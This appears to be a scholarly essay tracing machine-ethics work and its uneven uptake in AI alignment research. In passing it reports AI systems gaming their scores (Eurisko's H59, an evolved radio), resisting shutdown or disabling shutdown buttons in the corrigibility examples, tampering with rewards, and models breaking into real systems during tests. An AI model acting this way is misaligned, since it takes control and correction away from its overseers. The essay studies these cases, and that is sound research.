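Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, count MedEthEx and Arkin's governor for armed robots as early examples of explicit ethical agents. Agents can also be unethical in these senses. For example, a home computer becomes an implicit unethical agent when a virus makes it send spam.

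*Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) accepts that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree. Weld and Etzioni's softbot is a borderline case because it reasons with a written rule against destroying files but has no information about why doing so would be wrong.

Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agents, since implicit ones were too modest a goal and full ones might never exist. Some people objected that a machine cannot do ethics without consciousness. Moor answered that a chess program is not conscious but plays well because it receives the right information and processes it properly. This comparison works if ethics consists of choosing the right action, as chess consists of choosing the right move. It will not persuade someone who thinks that motives matter too, since a robot can share out medicine fairly without caring about any of the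 patients.

Moor considered the lack of common-sense knowledge a more serious obstacle, and language models have since removed much of it.

### The moral Turing test

In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser looked for a way to recognise a moral machine without first settling which ethical theory is right. Their paper, *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, adapted Alan Turing's test, in which a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In the moral version, the conversations are only about morality, and the machine passes if judges identify it no more often than they would by chance.

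Allen and colleagues found fault with this test and with two attempts to improve it:

- **Conversation.** The first version tests only what a machine says. A psychopath who knows what decent people say could pass it.
- **Actions.** In the second version, judges read paired descriptions of what a person and a machine did, with identifying details removed. But a machine that consistently behaved better than people would stand out, and so would fail.
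- **Comparison.** In the third, judges decide which of the two acted less morally, and the machine passes if they do not pick it more often. This rewards good conduct, but a machine could win most comparisons and still occasionally do something terrible. Ordinary human behaviour may also be too low a standard.

The problem with the second version later appeared in an experiment with GPT-4. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) reports that 299 American adults rated moral judgements written by people and by the model, without knowing which were which. They rated the model's answers higher on almost every measure, so it did well by the comparative standard. But when asked to identify the source, they did better than chance, possibly because the model's answers were better. The participants judged writing, so the experiment did not test how GPT-4 would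 act.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz rejected the moral Turing test in 2016, arguing that successful imitation cannot establish moral agency. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) grants them this but suggests that the test might still help people who only want machines to match human values. Even this more limited use has a weakness, because a machine trying to deceive its judges would also have a reason to pass. Bohn defended the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, Diane Proudfoot criticised it in 2024, and Bohn replied the following year.

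### Agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed to do without minds altogether. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they argued that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction" at which people describe it, meaning the set of features they choose to observe. At a given level, an agent must meet three criteria:

- **Interactivity:** it and its environment can act on each other.
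- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without an immediate outside cause.
- **Adaptability:** its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it can also cause moral good or evil. They imagined watching a hospital's security camera as one doctor cures a patient and another kills one. If both doctors meet the criteria for agency at this level of abstraction, both are moral agents, even if one turns out to be a machine.

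One of their examples was MENACE, a device that Donald Michie made from matchboxes and coloured beads in the early 1960s to play noughts and crosses. Someone watching a single game sees it respond and make moves, but not learn. Its play improves over a whole tournament, so someone watching at that level would call it adaptable. Someone who opens the matchboxes finds a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, and would no longer call it adaptable.

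This makes agency seem to result from the observer's ignorance. A hospital's engineers, who know how the robot doctor works, might deny that it is an agent, while the patients might say that it is. Floridi and Sanders could reply that each level suits a purpose, and that the patient's level is the right one for judging what happened to the patient. But both groups may take part in the inquiry, and the theory does not specify whose description should prevail.

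Floridi and Sanders also separated accountability from responsibility. A machine is accountable if it is the source of a good or evil act, and people can respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Responsibility, in the sense that justifies praise and blame, requires mental states that the machine may lack. This distinction makes their conclusion less radical than it sounds. People also modify and disconnect faulty lifts without calling them moral agents, so a critic can accept nearly all of the conclusion and object only to the word "moral".

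Deborah Johnson, an American philosopher of technology, argued instead in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006) that computers are part of the moral world but are not moral agents. She agreed that they are not neutral tools and that they have a kind of intentionality, since their internal states direct them towards certain responses. But designers create those states and users set them in motion, so an explanation of what a program did has to include their intentions as well as the program's own states. In her view, a moral agent's actions must come from its own intention to act, which a computer cannot form.

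Learning programs make this argument harder to defend. Eurisko's heuristic H59, which credited itself with other heuristics' discoveries, existed because of Lenat but served no intention of his. Children also get many of their aims from parents and teachers, yet people come to regard them as agents. Johnson can answer that people have a freedom that programs lack, but then her conclusion depends more on human freedom than on the origin of a machine's states, and philosophers disagree about freedom at least as much as about machines.

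### One more artefact

In a 1998 paper, Joanna Bryson and Phil Kime, then at the University of Edinburgh, argued that people found these questions pressing because they were confused about themselves. In their view, people feel obligations towards those they identify with, such as their families and neighbours. People also define humanity by what separates it from other animals, especially language, mathematics and reason. When a machine shows some of these abilities, people identify with it too closely. They then expect it to have human motives, such as a desire for power, or they value it too highly.

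Chess computers beat most people at chess but have no representation of human society in which to seek power. Bryson and Kime argued that the real dangers of AI were the same as those of factories, weapons and political systems, which careless or malevolent people can misuse. They approved of how credit card companies used machine learning. A program flagged unusual purchases and an employee then telephoned the customer, so nobody was arrested solely because a program had flagged a purchase.

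Bryson and Kime did allow for some duties towards machines. They argued that if it is wrong to burn books, it is also wrong to destroy a machine that holds the same kind of knowledge. They saw that this could make a machine more important than a person, but pointed out that societies already sacrifice lives for political systems and religions. In a later version of the paper, *Just an Artifact*, they added that cultures had not yet adjusted to language and reasoning no longer being uniquely human.

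Their diagnosis explains why people might believe in dangerous or deserving machines on poor evidence, but it does not show that the belief is false. Omohundro later derived a robot's motive for self-preservation from the robot's goal, so his argument does not project human ambition onto it.

In 2000 the AISB held a symposium on AI, ethics and "(quasi-)human rights", where Whitby and Oliver discussed how to avoid a robot takeover. Bryson (2000), in *A Proposal for the Humanoid Agent-builders League (HAL)*, suggested a professional body for people who build humanlike agents. One reviewer took it for a joke. Bryson admitted that the subject was fun but had a serious concern, that companies could profit by making people devote time and money to machines that did not need them. Her model was the magicians' societies, which teach their members ethics and warn the public about the deceptive power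 of magic. Members of HAL would make three promises:

1. **Honesty.** They would not persuade customers that an agent's needs matter as much as those of people or animals, and would state that its joy or suffering was a programmer's device.
2. **Serenity.** Because customers would become attached to agents anyway, every agent that learns would come with a way to save its state. Bryson called this the "Right to Autosave", and it belonged to the customer.
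3. **Selflessness.** They would not build an agent that knows suffering, has political ambitions or has good reason to fear death.

Bryson had become worried while working on Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, in 1993 and 1994. Strangers, including doctoral students, kept telling her that it would be unethical to unplug Cog, which was then a collection of metal and motors that did not work. The project's leaders first answered that, to be safe, people should treat a robot as deserving moral attention once they began to empathise with it. Bryson replied that people empathise with soap opera characters and pet rocks, yet fail to empathise with their own relatives because of differences in religion.

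She thought consciousness was an even worse criterion because nobody agrees on what it means. If it means having memories that one can report, then a robot she had programmed was already conscious, since it could report where it had been and its past battery levels, but she felt no duty to save it. She preferred to look for lasting changes in behaviour after bad treatment, a measure taken from research on pigs. Designers do not need to build that vulnerability into a machine, and she thought they would be wrong to do so.

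The third promise depends on the builder knowing how to avoid creating suffering. That was reasonable to assume when a programmer had written the robot's memory and its complaints about the battery, but it is harder to assume when a system learns its behaviour in training.

### Consciousness as a condition

Steve Torrance, a British philosopher of cognitive science, took consciousness more seriously. James and Scott (2008) report in *Robots & Rights* that, in a London talk that January, he distinguished moral "producers", which have duties, from moral "consumers", whose needs create duties for others. Chickens are consumers but not producers, and some robots might be the reverse.

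Torrance also distinguished three kinds of autonomy. A self-navigating car has functional autonomy because it needs little input from people. An organism has organic autonomy because it maintains itself. Moral autonomy is the ability to make moral decisions, and he warned that it does not follow from functional autonomy. People who confuse the two might treat a battlefield robot as responsible for its actions and let its makers "off the hook".

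Torrance said most people connect moral agency with empathy, which seems to require consciousness. He thought true moral agency would need a new and perhaps more biological approach to robotics. A program that follows deontic logic could still act ethically without being conscious. He allowed that robots might also acquire obligations and protections without consciousness. In Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", a robot earns money by making things and gains a legal right to keep it. Torrance argued that if the law forbade people to steal from such a robot, moral obligations would follow.

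This concession weakens the claim that every kind of moral status requires consciousness, but not the claim that the kind chickens have requires it. Stealing from the robot could be wrong because it breaks a useful legal arrangement, as stealing from a company does, whereas hurting a chicken is wrong because of what the chicken feels. It remains difficult to find out whether a machine feels anything, and Torrance's distinctions provide no test for that.

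In *The Turing triage test*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow proposed a test for whether a machine has moral standing. In a medical emergency, someone can save only one of two patients. An AI then takes the place of one patient. It has reached human moral standing if the choice is still the same kind of dilemma, so that it would sometimes be reasonable to save the machine and let the person die. Sparrow argued that future AIs could probably pass if personhood depended only on cognitive abilities, and took this as a reason to doubt that it does. He thought that personhood also depends on responses such as grief and remorse, which people could feel towards a machine only if it had an expressive body and face. But paralysis can take away a person's ability to express themselves without taking away their moral standing, so expressiveness cannot fully explain personhood either.

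### The responsibility gap

Whatever a machine's status, victims will want to know who is to blame when it harms them. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that for machines that learn, the answer may be nobody. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had some control over it.
2. A machine that goes on learning in use acts on rules that nobody wrote.
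3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot foresee or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. When it does harm in such a case, nobody is responsible.

Sparrow applied this to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the robot could be held responsible. The programmer cannot control a system that makes its own choices, the officer cannot predict those choices, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but not mature enough to bear full blame. He added the premise that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for unlawful deaths, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

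Critics have attacked the first step most effectively. A dog's owner cannot foresee each bite, but is still responsible for letting a dangerous dog run loose. Similarly, a company that releases a machine it knows is unpredictable is responsible for taking that risk. Formosa and Ryan attribute the dog example to Sven Nyholm, who thinks responsibility is often spread over a network of people. The comparison works when someone has been careless, but less well when everyone has taken reasonable precautions and the machine still does something nobody imagined.

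The third step is also too strong. Developers who cannot predict individual actions may still be able to limit the range of possible actions, as Gordon did by checking her rovers' plans after each change. Many accidents with learning machines also involve ordinary human mistakes, such as the misconfigured tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems.

Others accept the gap and propose to fill it by law. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin suggested a compulsory tax or insurance for everyone who uses self-driving cars. If such cars caused one serious injury a year for every 10,000 on the road, and each injury cost £1 million, an annual levy of £100 per car would cover the cost. Victims would be compensated without anyone having to prove fault. But the levy does not identify a wrongdoer, and John Danaher has pointed out that people may still want to see someone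 punished, a problem he called the "retribution gap". A society might come to accept that gap for car accidents. Sparrow's case is harder, because the laws of war exist partly to punish those who kill unlawfully, and insurance would not do that.

### Reasons for building moral machines

If moral machines raise so many problems, their designers need good reasons for building them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examined the reasons that machine ethicists had given. By an artificial moral agent they meant a robot that reasons about moral matters without immediate human input, and not only about safety. They rejected every reason:

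- **Such machines are inevitable.** Robots will certainly enter hospitals, but that does not mean people must give them moral decisions. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, only advises a human operator.
- **They will prevent harm.** A lift door needs a sensor to stop it closing on people, not a conscience.
- **Complex robots are unpredictable and must govern themselves.** People can restrict where such robots operate. Nobody can predict the moves of the Go program AlphaGo, but it can do no damage on a Go board.
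- **The public will trust them.** It is inconsistent to expect a machine to be unpredictable and also to expect people to trust it.
- **They will refuse immoral orders.** A car that will not start for a driver who has been drinking might trap a woman who is fleeing a violent partner.
- **They will reason better than people.** This assumes an agreed standard of moral truth, and people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them.
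- **Building them will teach us about morality.** People's actual moral judgements depend on emotion and circumstance, so a machine that applies an ethical theory reveals little about them.

They called for a moratorium on selling robots that are supposed to reason ethically, and asked machine ethicists for better arguments.

Formosa and Ryan replied that safety is not always enough. A safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it might not rescue someone who has fallen in. A self-driving car may have to choose between the safety of two people. A robot designed only for safety would make a patient take medicine she has refused, whereas EthEl weighs the possible harm against her autonomy. They accepted that a toaster needs no ethics, and wanted people to decide case by case which machines do.

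These examples show that somebody has to make a moral choice, but they do not always show that the machine has to reason about it. A designer could decide in advance that the robot must never force medicine on anyone, and the robot would then be an implicit agent in Moor's sense. The reply is stronger when the work is so varied that no designer can settle the choices beforehand.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) is a joint reply by machine ethicists who agreed on little except that the research is worthwhile. Susan and Michael Anderson denied that they wanted machines to make every moral decision, and blamed a machine's unethical behaviour on the people who design and build it. Ben Byford argued that some decisions, such as those of a self-driving car, must be made faster than a person can make them. Alan Winfield builds robots with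 simple ethical rules but was sceptical about using them in the real world. He wanted to find out what machinery ethical behaviour requires. This reason for the research is scientific, so a ban on selling such robots would not affect it.

### The dispute over model welfare

In 2026 companies began arguing with each other about what people owe to machines. In October, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective from 12 November. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026), the ban applies only in extreme cases and does not cover ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect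 its AI's feelings* (December 2026) reports that he called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

Suleyman's position is close to Bryson's. In a 2025 essay he urged companies to build AI "for people", not to be a person, and warned against systems that merely seem conscious. Anthropic's ban resembles the first answer Cog's designers gave about unplugging it, which was to err on the side of caution. But Cog's designers knew what every part of their robot did, while neither Anthropic nor Microsoft can search a language model's code for a line that produces suffering, or confirm that there is none. The model's own statements are poor evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from people who had them. Arnold and Scheutz raised the same objection to the moral Turing test, and it applies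 to confident denials as well as confident claims, since developers can also train a model to deny having feelings.

The two sides also disagree about what caution costs. Suppose there is a probability p that the models can suffer, that a precaution would prevent suffering of amount S if they can, and that it costs C. The precaution is worthwhile if

p × S > C.

A ban on extreme cruelty burdens users very little, so even a small p may justify it. If Suleyman is right about control, C is much larger, because it includes the harm an uncontrollable model could do. But his argument is about what developers teach their models, while the ban restricts what users do to them. The two overlap somewhat, since later models may learn about the ban from their training text. Researchers could test his prediction with the method Højmark and colleagues used to measure reward-seeking. They would give two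 copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether their welfare matters and compare how readily each accepts being shut down.

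## What reached alignment research, what did not, and why

Many problems in alignment research resemble ones that symbolic-era researchers worked on, but resemblance does not prove influence. Reference lists are better evidence, because a citation shows that later authors knew of the earlier work, though not that they used it. A missing citation shows less, since authors can also learn of ideas through conversation or third parties. Below, "reinvented" means only that later authors raised a problem without citing the people who had raised it before.

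### Two founding papers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave machine-learning researchers a list of safety problems to experiment on. Only two of its 170 references are to work on symbolic agents. One, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes's 1969 paper on the frame problem, appears in a footnote suggesting that the problem seems related to side effects. The other, Weld and Etzioni's paper on the First Law, gets one sentence near the end.

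Amodei and colleagues' section on side effects does not mention Weld and Etzioni, who had worked on the same subject. It credits an informal 2012 discussion by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, "The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed". Amodei and colleagues thought that little earlier work on side effects existed. Their objection to listing every breakable object also applies to Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb, but they do not make the connection.

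*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) has only eight references, none of them to machine ethics, adjustable autonomy or multi-agent systems. Two are to 2008 works on the loss of control, one by Stephen Omohundro and one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was also one of the paper's four authors. In *New paper* (2014), MIRI announced corrigibility as "a new problem area in Friendly AI research".

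Soares and colleagues require that a corrigible agent create new agents only if those are corrigible too. Clarke had added a similar rule to Asimov's laws two decades earlier, forbidding a robot to help build another that was exempt from them. Clarke only stated the requirement, but Soares and colleagues showed why it is hard to meet. They analysed an agent that receives enough extra utility when it is shut down that it expects to do equally well whether or not this happens. This removes one motive to resist shutdown, but also any motive to keep the shutdown mechanism working. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery, and a version that ignores the shutdown button is worth 100 to it, while a version that obeys is worth 99. The agent will choose the version that ignores the button, however dangerous that would be in an emergency.

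Both papers use an experiment published in 2002 to illustrate how a program can game its goal. An evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Neither paper cites Lenat's work on Eurisko, a program in which the heuristic H59 had gamed its own score about twenty years earlier. But Omohundro had discussed Eurisko, so Soares and colleagues may have known the story through him.

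Amodei and colleagues also suggest that a system facing unfamiliar inputs could ask a person for help, but warn that "in time-critical situations asking for information may not be an option". The designers of Electric Elves had faced this problem in 2000, with real people waiting in a meeting room. Amodei and colleagues cite neither these designers nor Eric Horvitz. They do cite Moshe Tennenholtz, but for a reinforcement learning algorithm, not for his work on social laws.

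Later papers refer to more of the period. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) cites McCarthy and Hayes again. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, discuss the Andersons' programs and the top-down and bottom-up approaches of Allen, Smit and Wallach. Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025), in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, compare the two fields directly. Together these papers give the following picture:

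| Idea | What happened to it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that resist control | Taken up, mainly through Omohundro | Soares and colleagues build on his argument; neither founding paper cites Wiener or Good |
| The frame problem | Cited in passing | A footnote in Amodei and colleagues; a reference in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* |
| Constraints against side effects | Cited, but largely reinvented | Amodei and colleagues give Weld and Etzioni one sentence and credit Armstrong with the problem |
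| Programs that game their own measures | Reinvented | Both founding papers use the evolved radio, and neither cites Lenat |
| Rules against building uncontrolled successors | Reinvented | A condition in Soares and colleagues, without reference to Clarke |
| Adjustable autonomy | Reinvented | Amodei and colleagues raise the problem of slow answers without citing Horvitz or the Electric Elves team |
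| Model checking of agents | Related work cited, then set aside | Amodei and colleagues praise the verification of an aircraft system but say it is often not feasible for machine learning |
| Norms and electronic institutions | Absent | Neither founding paper cites this work |
| Ethical codes in deontic logic | Absent at first, with a related approach later | Kim and colleagues state ethical principles in modal logic |
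| Ethics learned from cases | Absent at first, later criticised | Kim and colleagues discuss and reject the Andersons' method |
| Machines as moral agents | Left to machine ethics | Vishwanath and Slavkovik treat it as a concern of that field |

The table covers only the ideas that two influential papers and a few later ones acknowledged, so it does not show what every alignment researcher had read. Wiener's case shows how much the results depend on which papers are chosen. Vishwanath and Slavkovik trace alignment back to his 1960 article, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, quotes its sentence about purpose in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Wiener is now recognised as an ancestor of the field, but its founding papers did not necessarily start from his work.

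### The symposium of 2005

The clearest case of work that did not reach alignment research is the 2005 AAAI Fall Symposium on Machine Ethics, which Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen organised in Arlington, Virginia. AIhub's *AAAI 2021 Spring Symposium on Implementing AI Ethics* (2021) traces much of the later work in machine ethics to discussions at the symposium. Yet neither founding paper of alignment cites anything from the symposium, and Amodei and colleagues cite no work with Michael or Susan Anderson as lead author.

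AAAI (2005) lists 19 papers and a preface. The Andersons and Armen presented their programs for two ethical theories, Bringsjord's group presented its deontic logic, and Powers presented his Kantian machine. McLaren drew lessons from Truth-Teller and SIROCCO. Wallach, Allen and Smit compared top-down with bottom-up designs. Another paper described the "Utilibot", a mobile robot based on utilitarianism. Others discussed Asimov's laws, the ethical status of robots and the legal status of a "nonbiological machine".

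Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted a paper to the AAAI's 2005 machine ethics symposium, which rejected it. He blamed poor reviewing in a published response, *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*. He also wrote that every paper about implementing machine ethics used logic, except Marcello Guarini's, which was about a neural network, and that the symposium should have considered reinforcement learning. In his view, a general intelligence learns its own model of what leads to reward, and that model would probably override ethical rules written separately in logic.

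Hibbard was a rejected author, and the published contents only partly support his account. The Andersons' programs Jeremy and W.D. relied on arithmetic, Truth-Teller compared cases, and Rzepka and Araki's paper was called "What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?" Hibbard was therefore wrong about logic, unless he used the word for almost any program with explicit categories. His remark about reinforcement learning has better support, since the term appears in none of the 19 titles.

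The organisers' statements suggest why they preferred explicit principles. In their *Guest Editors' Introduction* to a special issue on machine ethics, Anderson and Anderson (2006) expected experts to move towards consensus on ethical dilemmas, and said the task of machine ethics was to "codify these insights". They also thought that a machine should be able to justify an action by citing a principle, which a system that had only learned to give the right answers could not do. But they did not rule out learning. In a later book, they defined the field to include giving machines a procedure for discovering how to resolve dilemmas, and their own MedEthEx learned its principle from cases.

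Hibbard's paper, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), did not fit this programme well. He proposed that superintelligent machines should learn by reinforcement, with long-term human happiness as the reward. Following John Rawls, he wanted them to give priority to the least happy people. He noticed that such a machine might then kill someone who was incurably miserable, and proposed to prevent this by counting everyone who had died as maximally unhappy. But his central thesis was political, a call for a public movement to regulate the design of intelligent machines, backed by international treaties. A reviewer looking for ways to implement ethics could have rejected the paper without being prejudiced against learning, and the organisers did offer him a poster.

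The paper also contains an early dispute about reward. Critics in online discussions had told Hibbard that a machine rewarded for expressions of happiness would make huge numbers of smiling dolls. He called this absurd, because a superintelligent machine would recognise human happiness better than people do. His reply confuses what a machine can recognise with what it is trained to seek. A machine could recognise that a doll feels nothing and still make dolls if its reward counted their smiles. Højmark and colleagues' tests of o3 depended on a similar distinction.

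Hibbard had nevertheless chosen the subject that alignment researchers would take up. In their 2016 agenda, Amodei and colleagues cite a paper he published in 2012 on agents that tamper with their own rewards. The symposium had turned Hibbard away, and the agenda cites none of the authors it accepted. But the citation is to his later mathematical work, so it does not vindicate his 2005 paper.

### Friendly AI

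The loss-of-control argument reached alignment research largely through people outside university AI departments. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer in his early twenties, published *Creating Friendly AI* through the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. He assumed that a machine might rewrite its own code until it was far more intelligent than people, and he argued that Asimov-style rules imposed on an unwilling machine would not hold. He wanted the machine to treat its stated goals as an approximation of what its programmers meant, so that it would take a correction as useful information instead of an obstacle.

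Fourteen years later, "Corrigibility", which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argued that uncertainty about goals is not enough. In its example, programmers build a machine to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The machine might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resist being switched off before it had drugged them. It is uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about whether to maximise satisfaction. This idea developed within one community, with no contribution from the machine ethicists who had been working since 2005.

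By 2015 that community was helping to set the agenda. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, prepared a survey of research questions for grant applicants. Its acknowledgements list a research priorities document from Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey; a technical agenda from Nate Soares and MIRI; and a joint workshop of MIRI and Oxford researchers. By its own description, the institute's later map of the field "borrows heavily" from MIRI's agendas and from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

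Researchers in industry took up this material but kept some distance. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post introducing the 2016 paper, Olah (2016) described most previous discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground the concerns in real machine learning. He and his co-authors described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. They reworked the ideas of Yudkowsky's community in terms of machine learning, and the symbolic tradition appeared in their paper mainly as background.

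### From writing knowledge to learning it

AI's change in methods could explain the loss. If it were the main cause, alignment researchers would have ignored systems with hand-written rules but kept earlier work that used learning.

Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Amodei and colleagues concentrated on reinforcement learning and said that some of their problems make sense only in that setting. A dont-disturb constraint refers to facts such as "this file is on tape", and a network that learns from pixels has no list of such facts to check. The shift from explicit facts to learned networks also makes Gordon's proofs about rovers harder to reuse.

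The shift to machine learning explains why engineers could not simply reuse old systems, but it does not explain why theorists overlooked old problems. Guarini's neural network and Rzepka and Araki's statistical method went uncited even though both used learning. The corrigibility paper is a stronger counterexample because it is not about machine learning. Its agent chooses an action, observes whether someone has pressed a button, and chooses another action from a finite list. The paper could have drawn directly on Pynadath and Tambe's constraints or the transfer-of-control strategies of Electric Elves.

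### The cost of common sense

A second possibility is that the symbolic methods demanded too much knowledge. Charisi and colleagues call engineering common sense "notoriously elusive", and think that symbolic methods suit limited domains where designers can predict which decisions will arise. They illustrate the difficulty with Stuart Armstrong's "Cake or Death" problem, in which an agent is unsure whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. Any moral philosopher could answer this easily, but a machine has to be given the answer.

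If the work of writing rules held these methods back, interest in them should return as that work decreases, and it has. Amazon's policy checks and AgentSpec both bring back explicit rules, with a language model doing much of the writing.

The explanation works less well for ideas that needed little common sense. Horvitz's method needed only a probability and a few values, and Electric Elves ran for months in a real office. Impracticality also doesn't explain a missing citation, since an impractical solution can still be worth mentioning in later work on the same problem. Amodei and colleagues wanted an agent to do its task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", very close to what Weld and Etzioni had tried to provide.

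### Separate rooms and separate money

Perhaps the people concerned did not meet. The programme of the 2005 event supports this explanation. AAAI held separate symposia there on machine ethics, on mixed-initiative assistants, which were Horvitz's subject, and on roles. The chairs of the roles symposium included Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre, two specialists in norms for agents. Before alignment research existed, several groups in symbolic AI were already working separately on the problem of controlling agents, so someone who discovered one group would not necessarily have heard of the others.

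Funding may also have directed researchers' attention. The US National Science Foundation partly funded the Andersons' report on their symposium. A grant programme of the Future of Life Institute, whose agenda MIRI had heavily influenced, supported Paul Christiano's work on the 2016 paper. But in 2015 the same programme also funded Wendell Wallach, and Vincent Conitzer for a project on building ethics into AI, so it cannot have kept the two groups entirely apart.

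Venue was not much of a barrier. Weld and Etzioni presented their paper at an AAAI conference, the Andersons held an AAAI symposium, and Soares and colleagues presented a paper at an AAAI workshop. If separation mattered, it must have been between groups of researchers who read one another's work and thanked one another in their papers, rather than between organisations.

A better test is whether ideas move between the two fields when a researcher works in both. Roman Yampolskiy, whose work on AI safety Amodei and colleagues cite, also co-wrote Charisi and colleagues' paper on machine ethics, which discusses Armstrong's puzzle about cake and death. One case proves little, and another co-author may have suggested the puzzle. A fuller test would compare citations in many papers with and without such a shared author. If shared authors made no difference, the case that the fields were separate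 would be much weaker.

### Different aims

Vishwanath and Slavkovik attribute the loss to the two fields' different aims rather than to oversight. In their account, machine ethicists try to embed ethical theories in machines, while alignment researchers try to make AI behave as people intend, and the connection between alignment and ethics is "rather weak". They also think alignment researchers avoid moral theories because philosophers disagree about them. They quote Iason Gabriel, who argued in 2020 that the task is to choose principles that suit a world of reasonable disagreement, not to find the true theory.

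This is a difference of premise. The Andersons expected ethicists to progress towards consensus, and planned to codify the result. If the disagreement is permanent, there will be nothing to codify in the hardest cases, and it makes sense to study how to combine people's views. Vishwanath and Slavkovik see problems with that too, because developers have to decide whose values count, and values change after a model has learned them.

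Kim and colleagues found a related confusion in the word "values", which can mean what people want or what is ethically right. A machine can learn what people want by watching them, but it cannot learn what is right that way. They mention a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians, but might have learned to jostle people if it had been trained on a crowded New York street.

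They make a similar objection to the Andersons' reliance on experts. They argue that to know whether ethicists' intuitions match valid principles, a designer must already have the principles, and could then give them to the machine directly. This doesn't follow, because a designer may be sure of some cases without being able to state the principle behind them. Still, the objection shows that at least a few researchers who described their subject as value alignment had read the machine ethicists and had reasons for disagreeing with them.

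The two fields also differ on restraint. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no reason to deceive. They argued that an agent with such a reason would look for ways to mislead people that a penalty for deception did not cover, and they compared adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They noted that simple agents are easy to switch off, and that the problem arises only when an agent can think of disabling the switch. From this point of view, dont-disturb solved an easier problem, because Weld and Etzioni's planner checked its own plans and never looked for loopholes.

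Different aims therefore explain well why alignment researchers did not take up deontic logic and moral agency, but not why they neglected work that shared their aims. Weld and Etzioni feared that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. Friday's designers wanted it to act as its user intended and ask when unsure. Both projects count as alignment under Vishwanath and Slavkovik's definitions. If aims had decided which earlier work survived, these projects should have been among the first that alignment researchers cited.

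### "Too early" once more

The last explanation is that AI researchers kept putting the question off, as the group at Serbelloni had done in 1972. Hibbard complained of this in 2005, writing that the symposium's only discussion of the larger social dangers was a paper in which Bringsjord tried to rebut them. The habit was still common in 2016, when four White House symposia on AI were held over the summer. Conn (2016) reports in *Transcript* that researchers there often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues. She had reason to notice this, since she worked for the Future of Life Institute, which wanted more attention to long-term risks.

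Speculation about superintelligence fared better in the reference lists than practical work on near-term agents. Soares and colleagues built on Omohundro and Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines that did not exist, while Weld and Etzioni's softbot and the office agents of Electric Elves together got one sentence. If postponement had decided which ideas survived, the practical work should have done better. Postponement may have had an indirect effect, because most AI researchers would not discuss the long-term question, so outsiders took it over and cited the work they knew.

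No single explanation covers every row of the table. Different aims explain why the ideas about moral theory were not taken up, and the change in methods explains much of the neglect of verification and planning. The earlier work on side effects and adjustable autonomy shared the aims of alignment research, and its problems remained after the methods changed, so the best explanation for its neglect is that the two groups of researchers were separate. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and the explanation would be much less plausible if one of the later authors said they had read the earlier work and found it useless.

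The gap between the two fields has since narrowed, and ideas now also move from alignment into machine ethics. In January 2026, the AAAI's machine ethics workshop in Singapore included a paper on corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than the whole of human value, and starts from the five conditions that Soares and colleagues set out.
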